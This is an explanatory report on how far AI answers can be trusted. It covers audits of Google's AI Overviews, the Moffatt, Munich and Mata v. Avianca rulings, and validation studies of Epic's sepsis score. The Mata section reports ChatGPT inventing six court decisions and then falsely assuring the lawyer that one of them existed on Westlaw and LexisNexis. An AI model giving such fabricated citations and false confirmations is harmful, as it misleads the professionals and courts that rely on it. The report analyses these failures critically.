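Two of the errors show how much the quality of the links matters to a reader who checks them. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a reader could open all three and still not know which was right. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google replied that there was no record of his induction, but a reader could have found the mistake by opening its link to the organisation's own list, which includes him.

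Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's corrected version of the test uses about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions, and that Gemini models' accuracy on the two versions differs by only about three points. That is a fair answer to the first complaint but not the second, since both versions ask the same sort of question. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that for SimpleQA, OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rate on everyday searches is probably lower.

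This also weakens the article's most quoted claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But the calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Overviews appeared on only about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and its post about the study advertises the platform. People checked HallOumi's judgments on a small sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi could not see which text Gemini had used. It compared claims with the linked passages, so support elsewhere on the same page would not count.

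These problems affect the absolute figures more than the change between October and February, because Oumi used the same questions and method both times. Longer overviews or shorter linked passages could still explain part of the fall in support, but Oumi doesn't report their lengths. The study also doesn't settle whether Google should put overviews at the top of the page, which, as The Decoder notes, depends on whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary results.

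### Health questions: links that don't indicate better advice

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested overviews on health questions, where mistakes can do more harm. In September 2026, the Northwestern University researchers put 3,611 questions to Google and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with a physician-written marking scheme for each question. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against these schemes.

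The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost (89%) were for leaving something out, so these scores don't show what share of their statements were true. The marking schemes were also designed for chatbots, which tend to write longer replies. When a question involved an emergency, 94.9% of overviews directed the reader to care with appropriate urgency.

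More worryingly, some overviews made errors that physicians had predicted. For 2,065 overviews, the marking scheme named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim.

To check the links, Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of Oumi's model, which judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. They then compared its verdicts with human judgements on 100 statements. It accepted 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported and rejected 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported. A standard correction for an imperfect test gives

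share supported = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

or about 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Another 20.8% of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no link at all.

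The overview had no links at all for 17.6% of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, and 6.4% of low-risk ones. Question length seems to explain much of the difference. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

Overviews whose links supported more of their statements did not score higher on the physicians' marking schemes. The rank correlation between the share of statements supported and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect relation. Overviews without links scored 40.4% and those with links scored 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

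Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The web pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus. Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves. Or it may write the answer first and then look for links that fit. Their data can't distinguish between these.

The presence of a link is evidence that an overview is accurate only if accurate overviews have links more often than inaccurate ones. If nine in ten of each have links, seeing one should not change how likely a reader thinks the overview is to be accurate. Citations can still raise trust, so links can give an overview more authority even when their presence is not evidence of accuracy.

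An individual answer can also be false even when a source supports it. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post on his website about a hot-dog-eating championship that he had invented and claimed to have won. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited his win.

Still, the correlation of 0.01 does not show that unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones. It was measured across whole overviews, which lost most of their points for omissions, and checking links can't detect those. Errors by the automatic checker would also hide a weak correlation, and there was a slight one on the shorter questions (0.06). Opening a link and finding a reliable page that confirms a statement is much stronger evidence for it than just seeing the link.

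### Why another audit found far fewer unsupported claims

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, got a much better result in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google. These produced 7,583 overviews, which they split into about 98,000 small claims. Only 11.0% of the claims lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

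| | Hard factual questions (February) | Health questions | Trending searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Oumi | Northwestern | Washington University |
| Text used to check a claim | The linked passages | Full pages linked to that statement | Full text of every page the overview cites |
| Claims with support | 67% | About 57% | 89% |
| Overviews with full support | 44% of correct ones | Not reported | 42% |
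| Were the answers right? | 91% correct | 38% of physicians' points | Not measured |

About half of the trending searches concerned sport, and a recent news story will often contain the score or date the reader wants. The health questions, by contrast, had a median length of 31 words and often described a person's particular circumstances.

But the subject can't be the whole explanation, because 94.8% of the claims in Xu and colleagues' 74 health overviews were supported. Length can't explain much either, because when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at shorter questions, the uncorrected share of supported statements rose only from 47.1% to 49.9%.

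Differences in method probably explain much of the rest. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages linked to the statement being checked. The looser rule is better for testing whether Gemini made something up, while the stricter one is closer to what a reader finds after clicking the link beside a sentence. The checking models also differed, and Oumi's was stricter than human judges in the health study. Google may also have changed the system between April and September.

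The 11.0% figure could be too high. Xu and colleagues did not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. They also counted weather forecasts as unsupported when the cited page had changed before they saved it.

The gap between the studies is smaller for whole overviews. In the trending set, 42% of overviews had support for every claim, close to the 44% Oumi found among correct overviews. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, an overview of that length would be fully supported only 22% of the time, so the unsupported claims must be partly concentrated in some overviews. A developer can describe the same product as 89% or 42% supported, depending on whether it counts claims or whole overviews.

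The two university studies' findings on source quality also seem to conflict, but they are compatible: overviews cite better sources than the first page of results as a whole, but no better than the results people are most likely to read. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues gave the cited sites an average of 0.73 and the whole first page 0.61. Half the links on the first page went to sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which lowered its average. The top three results alone scored slightly higher than the overview's sources (0.75 against 0.74). Agnoli and colleagues compared cited pages with the top five results and found that the cited pages scored slightly worse on four of six quality measures.

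### Releasing a more accurate model that is harder to check

In Oumi's figures, the February model gives 910 correct answers per 1,000 overviews on questions like these, up from 850 for the October model. But the number that are both correct and fully supported falls from about 535 to 390.

The new model is clearly better for a reader who believes every overview. But a reader who accepts an answer only after finding every claim in the linked pages can confirm about 145 fewer correct answers than before. She may be a nurse or a journalist, with more at stake than most people who search.

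Missing support also became a weaker sign that an overview was wrong. In October, about 315 correct overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Even if all 150 wrong ones did too, only 32% of the overviews with an unsupported claim would have been wrong. In February, the maximum was 15% (90 out of 610).

Because so few people open the links, average accuracy is a strong argument for releasing the new model, but readers will also catch few of the remaining errors by checking the sources. If people open a link on 1% to 3% of visits, whether or not the answer is wrong, they will do so for only about one to three of the 90 wrong overviews in every 1,000. Even then, the linked page may not show whether the overview is right, as with the Marley museum.

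The upgrade doesn't change an overview's authority, because the overview still appears in the same place, under the same name and with the same warning. The team could change that separately. Withholding every overview with an unsupported claim would remove about 520 correct answers per 1,000 and at most 90 wrong ones, or nearly six correct answers for each wrong one. Moving those overviews below the first few results would keep the correct answers available, and Agarwal and Sen's figures suggest that people would then click on other sites about as often as they do without an overview. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to switch overviews off when health questions become too complex or risky. That would prevent some harmful advice, but it could also remove many correct instructions to seek urgent care, unless Google kept a plain referral in their place.

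Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* reports that Google has added labels for a user's preferred sources and extended its "Highly Cited" labels across search. These labels may help readers choose between publishers, but they don't show whether a publisher's page supports the sentence beside the link. They could therefore make an overview look more trustworthy without making it easier to verify.

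## Air Canada, Google and Mata v. Avianca: who pays for relying on a wrong answer

Three rulings deal with who should bear the loss when an AI output is wrong. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had believed its chatbot. A court in Munich barred Google from repeating an AI Overview's false claims about two publishers. A federal judge in New York fined lawyers who had filed precedents invented by ChatGPT. Each case included an argument about how far people may rely on such statements without checking them.

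### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after the trip.

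Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund six days after that conversation. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Without a lawyer, Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

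The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so had cost them money.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase often attributed to the airline, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

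The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The chatbot's answer and the linked page both came from the airline's own site, so Moffatt had no reason to give one more authority than the other.

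Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, roughly the discount the chatbot had described. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. He made two $10 errors in calculating the damages, both in the airline's favour. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare with taxes and charges comes to $464.23, not $474.23. The damages should have been $670.88, but the order was still enforceable.

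The ruling does not bind other courts, and parts of it depend on how badly Air Canada argued its case. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't file a copy of them, so Rivers never had to decide whether they would have protected it. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

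### The Munich injunction against Google

The Regional Court of Munich I issued its injunction on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). One of the two publishers runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the other is its subsidiary. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent changes of name to avoid identification. A second version six days later added unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

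Google's system had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

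The court banned most of the claims and set a maximum fine of €250,000 for each breach. It ordered Google to pay 80% of the court fees. The publishers had asked for an injunction, not damages, so the court did not put a monetary value on the harm to their reputation.

#### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes an unlawful interference and someone who only contributes to it. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice put search engine operators in the second group for their ordinary search results. The court held that an operator had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation, because a duty to check every page in advance would endanger search engines, without which the internet would be practically unusable.

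The Munich court put the overview in the first group. Gemini had answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what customers should do. Above all, it had connected the publishers with certain companies, which none of the linked pages did. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It added that people can use the internet well without overviews, since they can already navigate it with ordinary links.

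It also considered what would happen to the publishers if Google were not responsible. They could not sue the websites, because the websites had never made the false claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

#### Why the links were no defence

At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court allowed that this might be true, but held that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. An overview is likewise complete in itself, and this one didn't indicate that it might be unreliable, so readers generally had no reason to check it. The court also remarked that the feature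 would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that an invented claim has no source to check.

Google also cited bad customer reviews to show that some of the claims were true. But Google had the burden of proof for factual claims that seriously damage a reputation, and the court held that reviews by unknown users did not meet it. Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims either. The court therefore treated them as untrue. A review that supports a claim may satisfy the grounding tests in the previous section, but it would not have been enough to prove the claim here.

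The publishers lost on two claims. One was that they worked with a particular debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown it was false. The other was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court held that neither overview contained this claim, although the closing line of the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, uses almost the same words about a "known scam" involving the shop.

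#### Google's reply and the appeal

According to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and announced on 12 June that it would appeal. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that the company did not explain how it distinguishes this answer from overviews in general. In another statement, which Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, Google emphasised that the vast majority of its overviews were accurate. The judgment was not yet final.

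Techdirt calls the ruling a big problem for Google because no AI system can be right every time, and suggests that the company might have to withdraw overviews in Germany. Google made a similar argument in court, but the judges found that it hadn't substantiated it. Because the publishers had complained twice, the judges did not need to decide whether a less demanding rule applies, under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. Under that rule, Google could publish some wrong overviews without penalty, but it would have to compare a disputed one with its sources even if the error was not obvious. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker says this part of the judgment may ultimately matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is.

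### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's claims over AI summaries that named sellers of cheaper imitations. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court considered the summaries a "new search result format". In its view, an average user would recognise that the AI gathered information from other websites, and the search engine had no "decisive influence" on the answers.

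The two outcomes are easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning, because the facts differed. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the summaries repeated information already on other sites. In the Munich case, the most damaging connection did not appear on any other site. But the courts also disagree about how an ordinary reader understands an overview and how much control the search engine operator has over it. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because treating every generated answer as the company's own could encourage the company to block too much.

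In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view. He cites a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, a Hamm ruling based on unfair-competition law, and a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability for overviews in principle. He does not discuss the Berlin decision. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that the Frankfurt court dismissed the claim because the overview was not false.

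The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle some of these questions. The Munich injunction can't reach that court, because German law does not allow appeals to it in interim proceedings.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year limit under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that limit. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine". He first asked it to argue his side and then made requests such as "show me more cases".

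Six of the decisions Schwartz cited did not exist. They had docket numbers and the names of real judges, but a careful reader could have seen that something was wrong. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a claim by another man whom an airline had not let board. Another decision cited itself as a precedent. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main US legal databases. The reply added little evidence because the same system had invented the case. A search of either database would have shown that the case was not there.

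In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York explained what the lawyers had done wrong. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the document's legal claims.

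Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague he had worked with for more than 25 years. Castel did not accept this trust as an excuse, just as he did not accept Schwartz's trust in ChatGPT, and held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without making any inquiry.

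Castel had started the sanctions proceedings without a request from Avianca, so he could penalise the lawyers only for bad faith, not for careless research alone. But Avianca reported on 15 March 2023 that it could not find most of the cases, and in April the court ordered the lawyers to produce them. Schwartz had already looked for *Varghese* without success. The lawyers nevertheless submitted excerpts and did not admit that ChatGPT had invented the cases until 25 May. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had told the truth earlier.

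The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented decision. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs, so it bore the cost of exposing the fake decisions.

### Invented citations and the accuracy of legal research tools

Lawyers and people representing themselves have continued to file invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about them, and by November 2025 it contained more than 500. The total does not measure how often AI legal research goes wrong, because it includes only errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

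Some judges have concluded that fines do not work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Specialist research tools are meant to prevent such errors by retrieving real legal documents before writing an answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such claims on more than 200 legal questions and published the results in 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, did so on 43%.

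The advertisement could be accurate despite these figures, since a link can lead to a real case that the answer misdescribes. But a lawyer could easily take "hallucination-free" to mean that the answer is right.

A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on 17% of questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. More than two in five of its complete answers therefore contained hallucinations, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately.

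The tools have changed since that test. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported overall scores of 74% to 78% for three legal research products and ChatGPT, compared with 69% for lawyers answering the same questions. A lawyer with an average record might have reason to defer to such a tool under Zagzebski's criterion from the first section.

That would not make it safe to file the answers unchecked, because one brief may depend on many of them. If a brief uses six answers and each has an independent 17% chance of a fault, all six will be sound only 33% of the time. Even at 2%, about one brief in nine will contain a fault. The Stanford questions were partly chosen to be difficult, so 17% may be too high for routine research, but checking that a cited case exists takes minutes and catches the kind of error that led to the sanctions in *Mata*.

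### Whether average accuracy mattered

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Munich injunction | Mata v. Avianca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relied on the output | A customer | Potentially, anyone who searched | Two lawyers |
| Who suffered the harm | The customer | Two publishers | The opponent, the court and possibly the client |
| Who had to pay | Air Canada | Google (most of the court fees) | The lawyers and their firm |
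| Main legal test | Reasonable care and reasonable reliance | An unlawful statement attributable to Google | Bad faith in failing to check |

None of the three rulings depended on how often the system was right. The Munich court had to decide whether particular statements were lawful, and an injunction of this kind does not require fault, so Oumi's finding that 91% of overviews were correct would not have helped it decide. In comments to the press, Google made its point about the overwhelming majority of answers, but that point does not appear among the arguments recorded in the judgment.

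In *Mata*, Judge Castel referred to "a reliable artificial intelligence tool" but never considered how reliable ChatGPT was. He based the sanctions on what each lawyer knew, or avoided finding out, about particular cases.

*Moffatt* is the ruling in which the chatbot's accuracy could have mattered, because the test was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A record of testing the chatbot on the airline's fare rules would have been relevant evidence, but Air Canada provided no such record. High average accuracy might not have been enough anyway, since a chatbot can answer 99% of questions correctly and still give the same wrong refund rule to every bereaved customer who asks.

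The rulings support holding professionals responsible for what they sign and companies responsible for what their AI tells the public, but only the first principle is firmly established. Rule 11 covered false citations before ChatGPT existed. Company responsibility is less settled because the Berlin court declined to treat the summaries as the search engine's own statements, and Air Canada might have had a defence if it had filed its contract terms.

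### What weight a warning had

None of the rulings decides what difference a clear warning beside the answer would have made. In *Moffatt*, the airline pointed only to a link. A general notice that the chatbot could make mistakes would have given the customer some reason to doubt the answer, but wouldn't have shown where to find the right one. A notice that the linked page took precedence would have supplied the explanation Rivers found missing, and might have made it less reasonable to rely on the chatbot.

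The Munich court counted the lack of a notice of unreliability against Google. It did not discuss Google's current "double-check responses" notice. That notice might weaken the court's point that readers had no reason to check, but not its rule that a speaker is liable even for statements that readers could disprove. The notice would also do little for the publishers, who could still lose customers who read it and decided not to take the risk.

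Avianca and the court warned the lawyers that the cases might not exist, which made the lawyers' position worse because they could no longer claim an innocent mistake. Castel does not mention any warning from ChatGPT's developer in his reasons, but a warning label on the tool could count against a lawyer in the same way. The customer in *Moffatt* had no comparable duty to check, so a company cannot assume that the same label would shift the loss to its customers.

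## The Epic sepsis score: a hospital alert and its threshold

In hundreds of US hospitals, software estimates every patient's risk of sepsis and interrupts staff when the estimate is high. Unlike the chatbots Moffatt and Schwartz used, it runs without anyone asking it a question. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three people who die in hospital have it, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are also common in other conditions.

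The score is part of the electronic health record sold by Epic Systems. The first version of the score, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up fixed weights for many facts in the patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. These facts include treatment decisions, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts a nurse or doctor to consider treating the patient for sepsis.

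This procedure gives the alert its authority, but staff may still ignore it. Staff at Saint Louis University Hospital responded to roughly 50% to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019).

### The 2021 validation at Michigan

By 2021, the model was in use at 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. That June, University of Michigan researchers published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the model's first independent validation. They examined about 38,500 adult stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

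The score's AUROC, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At a threshold of 6, the score identified 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and stayed below the threshold for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). It produced alerts on 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct.

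A specificity of 83% sounds high until we count patients. In 1,000 stays with a sepsis rate of 7%, the results would be:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 17% of the patients without sepsis trigger an alert, but there are 930 of them, so they produce 158 false alarms. The 70 patients with sepsis produce 23 correct alerts. So 13% of the alerts are correct, slightly more than the study's 12% because the actual sepsis rate was a little under 7%.

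Accuracy is a poor guide here. The score classifies 795 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a system that never raised an alert would classify 930 correctly. The absence of an alert is only slightly reassuring, because 47 of the 819 patients without one (5.7%) have sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients.

The study also found poor calibration. Its results did not support reading a score of 6 as a 6% risk, although a doctor might reasonably do so because Epic described the score as indicating "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". Weak discrimination is the more serious fault in an alert, because recalibrating the scores would not improve it.

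Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer than 23 of the 70 cases. The researchers' threshold of 6 was the one the hospital's operations committee had chosen for the hospital's own alerts, and it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

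Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the reply's statement that the model "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". These patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics promptly. They were about 5 in every 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 alerts. The other 18 patients in the "correct alert" cell were already getting prompt treatment. One in 38 is a better guide than 12% to the authority the alert deserved, because it takes into account what staff were already doing.

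### How much of the problem is the rarity of sepsis

To separate the effect of the sepsis rate from the effect of the score, it helps to work in odds:

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With a sepsis rate of 7%, the odds before the alert are 7/93. An alert multiplies them by 0.33/0.17, or about 1.9, which brings the probability of sepsis to 13%. If 30% of the patients had sepsis, the same alert would be right about 45% of the time. The low rate of sepsis therefore accounts for much of the false-alarm problem.

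But a better score could overcome it. Epic's revised model later achieved a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96% at one Ohio hospital, which means an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 15. At a sepsis rate of 7%, 1,000 stays would produce 42 correct alerts and 37 false ones.

Sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of patients. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found that the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish when many patients are already very ill. A hospital with a high rate of sepsis therefore can't assume that a larger share of its alerts will be correct.

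### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores that crossed the threshold only after a clinician had acted.

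A study at a South Carolina hospital supports this explanation. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

Kamran and colleagues then examined how much the result depended on timing. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 and calculated the original model's performance with three different cut-offs, ignoring any scores after the cut-off. The earliest cut-off was when clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

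| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first showed suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A doctor who orders antibiotics because she suspects sepsis can raise the score and trigger an alert, which she might mistake for independent confirmation of her suspicion.

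Clinicians' suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because less data is available earlier in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that, roughly, up to 0.09 of the 0.15 drop may be due to the harder task of predicting earlier, and the rest to the score's use of orders. The analysis also used each patient's highest score, and patients whom doctors began treating early had less time to reach a high one, which may be why the result was slightly worse than chance.

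### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using fixed weights, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits, in four health systems, all of which had retrained it.

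For each system, the researchers found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The share of correct alerts can be misleading on its own, as the Michigan column shows. It was 12% for the old model in 2018–19 and 13% for the new one, and specificity was 83% both times, but the new model caught 60% of cases, up from 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. Sepsis was also less common in the second study, which kept the share of correct alerts from rising much.

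Wong and colleagues also ran the original model in the background on the same patients, which is a fairer comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and when it caught 60% of cases, only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new model did better in all four systems. This time the results were also consistent with the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

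Another difficulty is that staff were receiving the alerts during the period studied. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so if an alert prompted a doctor to order both, the patient could count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived, and staff had already been getting alerts from the old model.

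Two studies avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, which had retrained the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 at three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained it. Live alerts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

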